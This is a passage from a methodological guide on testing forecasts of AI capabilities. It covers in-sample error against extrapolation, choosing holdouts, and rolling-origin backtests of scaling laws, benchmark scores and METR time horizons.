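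Scaling-law papers have still often ranked formulas by in-sample error. Bryant and Liu's own formula has the lowest or tied-lowest in-sample error on all nine of their datasets. They do not count this in its favour, because the formula has three more constants than the Chinchilla formula and would fit more closely anyway.

### Different curves can fit the same data

The floor of a scaling law is a common source of forecast error. Zhao and Ren note that estimating it adds uncertainty that is linked to the slope. Over a limited range, a curve with a higher floor and a steeper slope can look almost the same as the original. The invented curve from the first section has a floor of 2 and an exponent of 0.1. If the runs cover 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, a curve with a floor of 2.3 and an exponent of 0.132 stays within about 0.01 of it over that whole range. At 10^24 FLOPs, the first curve gives a loss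 of 2.40 and the second 2.51. Those losses correspond to scores of 91% and 79% on the invented multiple-choice test.

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, found the same problem in real data. They trained an image classifier on increasing amounts of data and fitted its error rate to a power law with a floor, using results up to 500 million training examples. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted these results almost equally well, with −0.24 fitting best. But the curve with an exponent of −0.40 most accurately predicted the results from one to two billion examples.

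They concluded that researchers should rank scaling laws by how well they extrapolate, and tested four formulas this way on 90 tasks. They fitted each formula to the smaller-scale results and used it to predict the rest. Their own formula, an S-curve that turns into a power law at large scale, extrapolated best on more than 70% of the image tasks. Bryant and Liu also made extrapolation their main test, but when they applied this 2022 formula to five published sets of language-model runs, it predicted the largest runs in every set less accurately than the Chinchilla formula did. The 2022 formula depends on a single quantity, while these runs vary both model size and training text.

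The choice of curve can move the forecast date of a capability threshold by years. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Moss estimated each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, and modelled ability over time with one of four curves. A straight line corresponds to time horizons that double at a constant rate. A quadratic curve lets growth speed up, a power law lets it speed up or slow down, and an S-curve levels off.

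All four fitted about equally well. Moss compared them with a score that predicts each observation from a fit to all the others, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. The dates at which the models would reach a 50% time horizon of one month, or of 125 years, were much further apart:

| Curve for ability | One month: mean (95% interval) | 125 years: mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
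| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

For the 125-year horizon, the straight line's interval begins in June 2031, a year and a half after the quadratic's central estimate. A forecaster who chose the straight line and reported only its interval would give the quadratic's central estimate almost no chance, although the data hardly favour one fit over the other. Moss acknowledges that the intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exactly known.

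Moss's score penalises unnecessary parameters because it tests each observation against a curve fitted without it. But the score can't distinguish between the curves, because nearly every omitted observation has others from the same period around it, and the curves agree over that period and diverge only afterwards. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date, but fitting it to the data barely changed the date assumed at the start.

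A commenter familiar with METR's data guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best if the analysis went back to GPT-2, but when Moss added the older models, the four curves were still nearly tied. The older models also put a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fit well, so the choice of starting date can also affect a forecast.

The choice of error measure can also favour one curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, and it was steepest in June 2025, which would mean that progress had already begun to slow. But they fitted the S-curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself and then scored both curves on those errors, which the few most recent models dominate. METR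 had fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The S-curve also has three constants to the exponential's two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, name in-sample evaluation as a key limitation, and present the S-curve as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

The next measurements did not fit the curve well. An S-curve of this type is at half its ceiling at its steepest point. Leading horizons were around two hours in mid-2025, which implies a ceiling of about four hours, or six if METR's newer task suite raises that ceiling as much as it raised GPT-5's estimate. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published in the same month as the paper, was 12 hours. Its interval was so wide that this one result doesn't quite rule out the curve, but nobody could have foreseen the miss from an in-sample error twelve times smaller.

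Trying many curves and keeping the one that fits best makes the problem worse. That curve's low error is partly due to luck, and the usual formula for its interval doesn't account for the search. A forecaster can limit this by choosing the functional form before seeing the data, or by comparing forms on forecasts made from past dates, as Epoch AI has done (see the section on rolling-origin evaluation).

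### When the process changes

A curve that correctly describes past models can still fail to predict later ones if developers adopt new methods. Reasoning models, for example, steepened the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index. No statistic calculated from the earlier scores could have quantified that risk, because none of the earlier models were made with the new methods.

Ge and colleagues offer a reason why a long record of steady growth may not show that the growth will continue. They treat ability as the product of several technologies, each of which improves along its own S-curve. They prove that, in a simplified version with evenly spaced S-curves, the product grows roughly exponentially while new technologies take over from old ones, then levels off after the last technology. In their fit to METR's data, ordinary language-model training passed its steepest point in November 2024,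 just after reasoning models arrived and began to drive the growth. Their projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

Under this model, the data up to a given date look the same whether or not another breakthrough is coming. Forecasters who extend the exponential assume that one will arrive in time, while those who extend the S-curve assume that none will. Evidence for either assumption has to come from knowledge of the research. The written forecast should include the probability of a timely breakthrough separately, because the width of a fitted band doesn't account for it.

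### When in-sample error is informative

In-sample error is a fair guide to forecast error when there are many points, the functional form is known and the forecast distance is short. With 100 runs spread evenly over the range of the earlier example, instead of six, the naive band for a forecast at x = 6, just beyond the data, would be ±1.9s and the correct one ±2.1s, so the naive band would be only slightly too narrow. At x = 9, the correct band would be only ±2.2s if the relationship is known to be linear, but ±4.7s if the forecaster has to allow for an x² term.

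Bryant and Liu's results show how large the gap can be in practice. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to five published sets of language-model runs, each named here after the paper, model or formula it came from. They then fitted it again without the roughly 10% of runs that used the most compute, and predicted those. An error of 0.01 is about 1% of the loss:

| Set of runs | In-sample error | Error on the held-out largest runs |
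|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Gadre | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Porian | 0.062 | 0.098 |
| Farseer | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| Muennighoff | 0.208 | 0.093 |

In four of the five sets, the error on the largest runs was 1.3 to 2.4 times the in-sample error. The gap was widest on the Farseer set, even though it has about 400 runs, which suggests that the formula caused the gap rather than a shortage of data. Bryant and Liu's own formula had an in-sample error of 0.003 on that set and an error of 0.005 on the largest runs.

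In the Muennighoff set, by contrast, forecast error is lower than in-sample error. The set includes models that saw the same text many times, which the Chinchilla formula can't represent, and the runs the formula handles worst are presumably mostly among the smaller ones used for fitting. In-sample error is therefore not a lower bound on forecast error, because the held-out runs may be easier to predict.

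Forecasts of capability thresholds rarely meet any of the three conditions. Ge and colleagues had 15 leading models, Moss's four curves show that the functional form is unsettled, and the threshold may be years away. By contrast, all the runs in the table are evaluated on loss, which is smoother than a benchmark score, and the held-out runs lie only a little beyond the fitted runs.

A poor in-sample fit is still a useful warning. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula, with its published constants, erred in a consistent direction on the paper's own runs. Much of this error came from rounding the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the formula's data term by about 13% at 10^11 training tokens. Zhao and Ren recommend looking for trends in the errors before using a curve to plan a larger run. If the curve is increasingly too high or too low as models get larger,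 its slope or floor is probably wrong, and extrapolating it will make the error larger.

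## Choosing what to hold out

A holdout is data that the forecaster sets aside before fitting a curve and uses only to test the curve. Given 50 models, a forecaster could hold out ten at random, the ten largest, the ten strongest, the ten most recent, or every model from one developer, and would probably get a different error each time. A threshold forecast concerns a model that is stronger and newer than any in the data, and usually larger. A holdout that closely resembles the models used to fit the curve therefore makes the forecast look more accurate than it is.

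### Random points and near copies

For a random holdout, the forecaster randomly sets aside perhaps a fifth of the models, fits the curve to the rest and uses it to predict the ones left out. Cross-validation repeats this until every model has been left out once. Both methods test how well the curve predicts another model within the range already measured.

Suppose a developer has nine training runs, spaced half an order of magnitude apart from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs, and holds out one at random. Seven of the nine have measured neighbours on both sides, so predicting any of them is interpolation. Predicting the smallest or largest run requires extrapolating, but only by half an order of magnitude.

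Random holdouts work well for detecting a curve that is too flexible, but they can't separate curves that differ only beyond the data, such as Moss's four curves for METR's time horizons. They can also miss a misleading run. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) describes a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that made forecasts of the largest model worse. Cross-validation on the smaller models did not detect the problem.

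Random splits are even less reliable when some of the models are near copies of each other. The fine-tuned models that Ruan and colleagues collected include five built on Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters: Meta's own chat version, two versions of Vicuna, OpenChat and WizardLM. Their scores range only from 53.7% to 56.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 80.4% to 82.7% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Holding out a random fifth of all the models would split this group about two times in three. The fit would then already include up to four scores within a few points of the one being predicted.

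All variants of one base model should stay on the same side of the split. The same goes for checkpoints (copies saved during training), repeat runs from different random starting points, and dated versions of one product. Even then, an interval that treats five near copies as five independent models will be too narrow.

A compute cutoff can separate closely related models. Code Llama 7B is Llama 2 7B trained on about half a trillion more tokens. In one test, Ruan and colleagues set the cutoff at exactly the compute of Llama 2 7B, which put that model in the fit and Code Llama 7B in the holdout. The extra training had changed the model substantially, raising its score on the programming test HumanEval from 13% to 34% and lowering its MMLU score from 44% to 31%, so this overlap probably did little harm. Overlap with a lightly fine-tuned variant could have done more harm.

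### The largest runs

A developer that wants to predict its next, larger run should hold out its largest existing runs. The test then resembles the real forecast, because both extrapolate from smaller runs to larger ones.

Choshen and colleagues collected the losses of 485 language models from many developers, spanning more than 40 model families, and estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws. In the main tests, they set aside the models with the most parameters in each family and predicted their loss from the smaller ones. The best error they typically obtained was about 4% of the loss. They don't expect much better, because retraining the same architecture from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%. Assuming that the largest model would do no better than the smaller ones gave an average error of about 18%. A holdout test should always include a simple baseline like this,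 because a small error means little if assuming no progress gives a similar one.

Fitting to more models generally lowered the error, even when the added models were small, and Choshen and colleagues call five a safe bet. Using models closer in size to the target also helped, but less consistently. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough for an error below 10%. In the Pythia family, the smallest models were poor predictors, but forecasts from the others stayed accurate even for a model 34 times larger. With only three or four models in the fit, one unusual run can change the result, so the holdout error partly reflects chance.

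Choshen and colleagues also found that fitting to checkpoints from the smaller runs, rather than only to their final losses, greatly improved the forecasts. But excluding checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of training cut the error for some models, including OPT and Pythia, from above 15% to between 4% and 10%. If the aim is to forecast a run that hasn't started, the fit must also exclude checkpoints from that run. Those checkpoints are useful for forecasting the final loss of a run already underway, which becomes predictable roughly a third of the way through training.

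Holding out the largest runs often leaves only one or two results to predict, and a curve can match one result by chance. These tests also concern loss, and results are much more mixed in the studies of benchmark scores below.

### The strongest models

An outside forecaster who doesn't know how much compute a model used can sort models by ability instead. The test then shows whether results from weaker models predict how well stronger models from any developer will do on a hard task.

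Ruan and colleagues ran both versions of this test. For base models (models with no training beyond the first phase), they fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4×10^22 FLOPs and predicted the 30 above that. On arithmetic tasks they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that amount, because many models below the original cutoff already had close to a perfect score, which made predicting the rest trivial. For tests of AI agents they held out the top 10% of models by score (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark, GPT-4 alone on the other). They estimated everything from the fitted models, including the values used to fill gaps in the data, so that no information leaked from the holdout.

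Curves based on underlying ability scores had a clearly lower mean squared error on the held-out models than those based on compute alone. To check that this didn't depend on one cutoff, the researchers varied the holdout from 60% of the models down to 5%. On tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly, the ability scores did much better than compute or model size in seven of eight setups. Compute did badly largely because the models came from many developers with different training recipes.

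The comparison with compute favours ability scores in one respect, because they come from the held-out model's own results on easier benchmarks. A developer knows the compute before training but has those results only afterwards.

The curves also failed in some cases. When Ruan and colleagues fitted a curve to the weakest 80% of models on one agent benchmark and used it to predict the top 20%, the forecasts were somewhat too low. For a safety threshold, that error would mean expecting models to cross it later than they actually do. On a transliteration task, the curve did not match the shape of the trend, possibly because none of the easier benchmarks covered that skill.

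Sorting models by the score to be predicted also creates a bias. If 20 models have equal ability and their scores differ only by chance, the two with the highest scores are the luckiest, so even a correct curve will underpredict their scores. This bias may explain some of the shortfall on the agent benchmark. A forecaster can avoid it by using something else to choose the holdout, such as compute or a separate benchmark.

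### Whole families, whole benchmarks and the latest releases

Holding out every model from one family tests whether a curve carries over to a training recipe that wasn't used to fit it. Choshen and colleagues tested a milder version. They took the part of the formula that depends on model size from another family and estimated the rest from the new one. In the OLMo family, this predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from the checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. It failed for T5-Pile, a family with a different architecture.

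Holding out a model family mostly tests interpolation if that family's models are no larger or stronger than the rest. The test then covers a new training recipe but not a new scale. A forecaster who expects both to change should also remove the largest models of the other families from the fit.

Holding out a whole benchmark tests whether the method works on tasks that played no part in developing it. The held-out tasks must not overlap with the ones left in. Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from their predictors before forecasting arithmetic, because solving them already requires arithmetic. Overlap is common, since one general score accounts for most of the variation across their benchmarks. A method that predicts one more test of general knowledge may still fail on a test of biology laboratory skills. A benchmark with 1,000 questions still provides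 only one test of whether a method transfers to new benchmarks.

Holding out the most recent models comes closest to testing a real forecast made on a particular date. The holdout then reflects whatever changed after the cutoff, such as new training methods or larger budgets. But a single cutoff gives only one test, and the result depends heavily on where it falls. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a straight line would look poor with a cutoff in mid-2024, because reasoning models appeared soon afterwards. With a cutoff a year later, the fit would include some of those models, and the same method would look much better. Repeating the split at many dates addresses this problem (see the section on rolling-origin evaluation). Newer models may also have been trained on a benchmark's questions, which raises their scores for reasons unrelated to ability. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their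 method ignores this.

### Why published tests disagree

Some researchers report that benchmark scores are predictable to within two points, while others find that most tasks don't follow a predictable trend. Their results differ mainly because of which tasks they chose, how tightly they controlled the training recipe and how far they extrapolated.

One of the successes is *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on a single data mix, with 20 training tokens per parameter, and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

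accuracy = g + (1 − g)·e^(−A·C^(−α))

Here g is the score from guessing, C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. The fits used runs of 3×10^18 to 6×10^21 FLOPs and predicted scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks the average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct formula averaged an error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 to 4.7 for methods that first predicted loss and then converted it to accuracy.

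Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, predicted a 70-billion-parameter model from eight smaller ones with the same data and architecture. Their method, Clustering-On-Difficulty, rests on the idea that one curve can't describe easy and hard questions together. It has four steps:

1. Run each small model 100 times on every question and record how often it succeeds.
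2. Group questions whose success rates rise in a similar way as the models get larger.
3. Fit a curve to each group, discard groups whose curve barely rises or levels off too low, and extrapolate the rest.
4. Convert the predicted score on the remaining questions into a score on the whole benchmark.

The average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55 percentage points, and the largest was 2.68. The average error was 3.10 points when fitting one exponential curve to each whole benchmark and 5.29 points when using loss as an intermediate step.

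Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, were much more pessimistic. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%) of 46 tasks from an earlier set of experiments. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy, or showed no trend. The 39% is the share of tasks where a simple transformation of loss gave a straight-line trend, not a success rate for forecasts, because they didn't measure errors on held-out larger models. They also counted tasks with a sudden jump as irregular, although an S-curve describes such tasks better than a straight line and can sometimes be extrapolated.

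Lourie and colleagues re-examined experiments from *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025). Working with the same models, Gadre and colleagues had predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% of its true value. But that average covered only 17 of the 46 tasks, the ones on which at least one 154-million-parameter model had scored 10 points above chance.

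Large errors on single tasks also offset one another in the average. For the same model, the predicted error rate on HellaSwag was off by 26%, and for models trained on two other datasets it was off by about 80%. A threshold usually concerns a particular ability, so the error on single tasks is more relevant.

Dropping tasks can make a forecast look more accurate than it was. Suppose a forecaster predicts scores on ten tasks and is off by 2 points on six of them and by 15 points on the other four. The average error is 7.2 points, but it falls to 2 without the four difficult tasks. If the forecaster drops them after seeing the large model's results, the 2-point average is meaningless. A rule for dropping tasks that uses only the small models' results is fair, because the forecaster could have applied it in advance, but the result then covers only the tasks that pass. The rule may well exclude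 tasks that test the abilities safety teams worry about, since small models often can't do them at all. A report of a holdout test should give the number of dropped tasks and the error with them included.

Passing such a filter doesn't guarantee a clean trend either. Gadre and colleagues kept CommonsenseQA as one of their 17 tasks, but Lourie and colleagues found that scores on it rose and fell in those experiments.

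Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and they warn that extrapolation is reliable only above a minimum compute that varies by task. Xu and colleagues discarded many questions at the third step, including almost half of those in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They still measured their error on the full benchmark, so discarding questions didn't make the error look smaller in the same way. However, the fourth step uses existing models to learn how to convert scores on the retained questions into scores on the full set. One model they suggest, Qwen2-72B, is about the size of the model they were predicting. A developer at the frontier has no such model to use. A simpler version without this conversion had an average error of 2.24 points and a largest error of 5.26.

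van Adrichem and colleagues tried to keep difficult tasks in the test by giving the models hints. They fitted one curve to the smallest models' results at every level of hinting, then used it to predict how the larger models in the family would score with no hints.

In both successes, the models shared one recipe. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss tracks ability even when the architecture changes, as long as the training data stays fixed.

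Small differences in set-up can change whether benchmark scores follow a clear trend. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of another group that had used some of the same training text and benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, the second group's scores followed a clean trend. The two groups had used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the second group's results showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

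The successful methods also worked less well when the training recipe changed. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a general web text dataset, scores on programming and mathematics stayed at chance. When Xu and colleagues applied their groups of questions to a different architecture, a mixture of experts that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the average error doubled to 3.1 points and the largest rose to 8.1.

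Recipe control can't be the whole explanation, because Gadre and colleagues controlled their recipe carefully and most of the 46 tasks were still irregular. Many of their models were very small, starting at 11 million parameters, and on some tasks even their larger models scored close to chance.

**Forecast distance.** Krajewski and colleagues predicted at most 6.7 times beyond their largest fitted run. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on programming problems from models with up to a thousandth of its compute, but Xu and colleagues point out that the prediction covered only a subset of the problems. Neither result shows that a forecaster can predict performance on a whole benchmark across a thousandfold increase in compute.

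### Matching the distance of the real forecast

The gap between the fitted data and the holdout should match the gap between all the available data and the real forecast's target. If a developer wants to forecast a run with 100 times the compute of its largest run so far, the held-out runs should use 100 times the compute of the largest run in the fitted data. A method for forecasting nine months ahead should be tested on models released nine months after the fitted data's cutoff date.

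Gadre and colleagues' successful forecast shows how much the compute gap between the fitted runs and the held-out model can matter. Their 6.9-billion-parameter model used about 24 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, which used about 2.4×10^20 FLOPs. When they removed that run, the gap grew to about 280 times and the forecast error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Part of the increase may be due to fitting five models instead of six, and the 0.05% was partly luck, since the same method was off by 2.94% on another dataset.

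Choshen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they predicted the loss of the 175-billion-parameter OPT model with a borrowed size term. The error was 15% when they started from a model with 30 billion parameters, 25% from one with 13 billion, and 37% from one with 8.7 billion.

The nine runs from the start of this section show what can go wrong when the distances don't match. Suppose the developer wants to forecast a run at 10^24 FLOPs, 100 times its largest. The benchmark score is 10% at 10^18 FLOPs and rises by 13 points with the first tenfold increase in compute, then by 11, 9, 7, 5 and 3 with each further tenfold increase. For simplicity, the scores contain no noise. The developer, who doesn't know that progress will keep slowing, fits a straight line to score against the logarithm of compute.

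| Runs in the fit (FLOPs) | Predicted run | Distance | Predicted score | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 to 10^21 | 10^22 | 10 times | 55.3% | 50% | 5.3 points |
| 10^18 to 10^20 | 10^22 | 100 times | 58.5% | 50% | 8.5 points |
| 10^18 to 10^22 | 10^24 | 100 times | 72.3% | 58% | 14.3 points |
| 10^20 to 10^22 | 10^24 | 100 times | 66.5% | 58% | 8.5 points |

If the developer holds out only the top factor of ten, as in the first row, the test shows an error of 5.3 points, but the real forecast, in the third row, is off by 14.3. Suppose the threshold is 65%. The forecast is 72.3%, so even after subtracting the test error, the developer would expect the run to reach 67% and cross the threshold. The run actually falls well short. If progress sped up instead of slowing down, the line would be too low, and the developer could fail to predict a real crossing.

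Holding out the top factor of 100, as in the second row, gives a better warning, but the test error of 8.5 points is still smaller than the final forecast's error of 14.3. This is because the test used a line fitted over a factor of 100 in compute, while the final forecast used one fitted over a factor of 10,000, and a straight line describes a bending curve worse over a longer range. In the last row, the developer fits the final forecast to the same width of data as in the test, and the two errors are equal. They match exactly only because this invented curve bends at a constant rate. With real data, it is still sensible to keep the widths similar, as long as enough runs remain.

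This rule requires runs over a wide range of scales. Testing a forecast across a factor of 100, with five runs in the fit spaced half an order of magnitude apart, takes runs that span a factor of 10,000. If a developer's runs span only a factor of 100, the same test would leave a single run to fit. That developer can test forecasts across a factor of ten and should describe anything further as untested.

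It also helps to report the error at several distances from the fitted data, to show whether it grows and how fast. In the example, a line fitted up to 10^20 FLOPs is off by 1.8 points at about three times the compute, 3.5 at ten times, 5.8 at about 30 times and 8.5 at 100 times. Owen's 2024 study of benchmark scores reported error this way, by the size of the compute gap. Gadre and colleagues object that the study didn't control for differences in architecture, training data and code between the models. Its errors therefore mix the effect of distance with the effect of changing recipes. This makes them less useful to a developer with one fixed recipe, but an outside forecaster has to deal with both effects anyway.

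A holdout also loses its value if the forecaster uses it to choose the method. Xu and colleagues compared five ways of grouping questions on the same 70-billion-parameter model. The one they recommend had an average error of 1.55 points, while the others averaged about 2.5 to 3.4. If a forecaster picks the best of five methods on a holdout, part of that method's advantage is probably luck and will disappear on the next model. It is safer to choose the method on one family of models and test it on another. After the test, the forecaster should refit the chosen curve with the held-out runs included, because they are the closest to the model being forecast.

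## Rolling-origin evaluation

Rolling-origin evaluation repeats a holdout test at many cutoff dates, called forecast origins. The forecaster fits a curve to the models known at an early origin, predicts the performance of later models, then moves the origin forward and repeats the process. Each round is a backtest, which uses past data to imitate a forecast made at an earlier date. Together, the rounds show how large the errors usually are and how they grow with forecast distance.

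### The procedure

The method comes from general research on forecasting. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, pointed out that researchers had not formally analysed the choices involved in such tests, which made their studies hard to replicate. For a single series of data, Tashman recommends rolling the origin forward, re-estimating the curve each time and using several test periods. For AI models, the steps are:

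1. List the models by release date, and note when each score became public.
2. Set a minimum training set that is large enough to fit the most flexible curve in the comparison.
3. Choose a window. An expanding window keeps every model up to the origin, while a fixed window keeps only recent ones, such as those from the past two years.
4. Fit each candidate curve using only what a forecaster could have known at the origin.
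5. Predict the later models, and record each error with its forecast distance.
6. Move the origin forward by one model or one period and repeat steps 4 and 5 until there is nothing left to predict.
7. Average the errors separately for each forecast distance, and compare them with the errors of a naive baseline.

An expanding window averages out more noise, but a fixed-length window adapts faster when the trend changes. The forecaster can also search for a flattering result by trying different windows. Inoue and Rossi warn about this in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* and propose tests that cover a wide range of window sizes.

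Each forecast distance needs its own average error because the curve that best predicts the next three months may not best predict the next year. *Sliding simulation* chooses a method for each distance based on its accuracy on data not used in the fit. On 111 series from a forecasting competition, this approach beat the competition's best method by a large margin.

The usual naive baseline is persistence, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one. A forecast's skill is 1 minus the ratio of its error to the baseline's error, so it is positive when the forecast beats the baseline. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air pollution, summarises each method by the longest distance at which its skill is still positive. A forecast that stops beating the baseline after four months can't guide safety preparations that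 take nine. However, a method with negative skill at three months and positive skill at seven would still get a seven, so it is safer to report the skill at every distance.

A persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed score, is easy to beat when scores nearly always rise. A forecaster who proposes an accelerating curve should therefore also compare it with a straight line.

### METR's time horizons from successive origins

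METR released its first time-horizon data in March 2025. The frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic had released the strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in late February, and its time horizon was about one hour. Extending the trend gives this forecast for a record-setting model released m months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

predicted time horizon = 1 hour × 2^(m/7)

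Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its forecast time horizon is about 2.4 hours. METR estimated 5.3 hours in January 2026. Opus 4.6 came out about eleven and a half months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its forecast is 3.1 hours, but METR's corrected estimate is about 12. The forecasts were too low by log₂(5.3/2.4) ≈ 1.1 doublings and log₂(12/3.1) ≈ 2 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the second error means a 12-hour time horizon arrived almost 14 months earlier than forecast.

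Successive rows of the table use later forecast origins. Each forecast starts from the latest record METR had published by its origin date and keeps the seven-month doubling time. The numbers in brackets are the misses, measured in doublings.

| Forecast origin | Latest record known then | Forecast for Opus 4.5 | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | 2.4 hours (1.1) | 3.1 hours (2.0) |
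| August 2025 | GPT-5, 2.3 hours | 3.3 hours (0.7) | 4.1 hours (1.5) |
| 20 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours (1.0) | 3.5 hours (1.8) |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, 5.3 hours | – | 6.8 hours (0.8) |

Every forecast is too low. A no-growth forecast made in March would have missed by 2.4 and 3.6 doublings, so extrapolating the trend still removed about half of that error. On 20 November, four days before the release of Opus 4.5, the trend and no-growth forecasts for that model are almost identical.

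The November forecasts were worse than the August ones, even though they were made closer to the outcome. METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an on-trend improvement over GPT-5, but the estimate for the model, 2.7 hours (uncertainty range 75 to 350 minutes), was somewhat below the 3.2 hours that a seven-month doubling time implies. A forecast that starts from a single model includes all the noise in that model's score, but fitting a line to many models averages out much of it.

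The forecasts in the table update the starting point but not the growth rate, whereas Tashman recommends re-estimating the whole curve. METR's fits in January 2026 gave doubling times of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. From the January origin, these rates predict 6.9, 7.8 and 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6, which are too low by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 doublings. The shortest window did best because growth had sped up. One outcome can't show that short windows work better in general, and the fit since 2024 uses the fewest models.

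Part of the miss on Opus 4.6 may come from measurement error. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon extends down to 5.3 hours, below all the January forecasts. METR also found that noise in the human task times probably makes the time horizons of the strongest models look too long. A rough correction for this noise lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7.6 hours, which would cut the March 2025 forecast's miss from 2.0 doublings to 1.3. METR considers the correction very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

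The forecast error also depends on which models are used as the target. Both models in the table set records. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 a month after Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives GPT-5.4's time horizon as 5.7 hours. The March 2025 forecast would have missed that by only about three quarters of a doubling. Records are the right target for a capability threshold, because protections are needed once the first model crosses it.

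### Comparing forecasting methods

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used rolling origins to compare six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. They took 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Two methods fit an S-curve directly from training compute or release date to the benchmark score. The other four first fit a straight line from compute or date to a measure of general ability, then an S-curve from that measure to the score.

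They tried two measures of general ability. One was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four roughly equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and then to the first three and predicted the fourth. The table gives the root-mean-square error on frontier models, averaged over the benchmarks. An error of 0.01 is one percentage point.

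| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasting from release date through the principal component gave the lowest error, 0.082, compared with 0.125 for release date alone. An intermediate step can help because the second stage can fit its S-curve to every model, while the first stage uses only the few at the frontier. It can also increase the error, as it did in the forecast from compute through Elo.

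The ranking at the top is uncertain. Each group contains few frontier models, the researchers skipped groups that had none, and some test periods lasted only two months. Part of the best method's lead is also probably luck, because it was the best of six tested on the same data. None of the six is a persistence forecast, so the results don't show how much any of them improves on assuming no progress. For their own forecasts of 2026 scores, Pimpale and colleagues chose the method that predicts Elo from date and then scores from Elo, since nearly all frontier models have public Elo ratings.

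Epoch AI ran a finer-grained comparison in April 2026 to find out whether progress had accelerated. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2. On each measure it compared eight curves:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with at most one bend, which the fitting program places automatically
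- five accelerating curves, the most extreme of which reaches infinity on a particular date

The first origins ranged from January 2024 to January 2025, depending on the measure, and the window then expanded one observation at a time. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main horizon in advance, which kept it from picking a horizon that favoured a particular curve. The six-month figure includes easier predictions only weeks ahead, so it may understate the error at a full six months.

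The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The single straight line did best on WeirdML V2. Several accelerating curves also did well on the other three measures, so Epoch AI could establish that progress had sped up but could not determine the exact growth rate.

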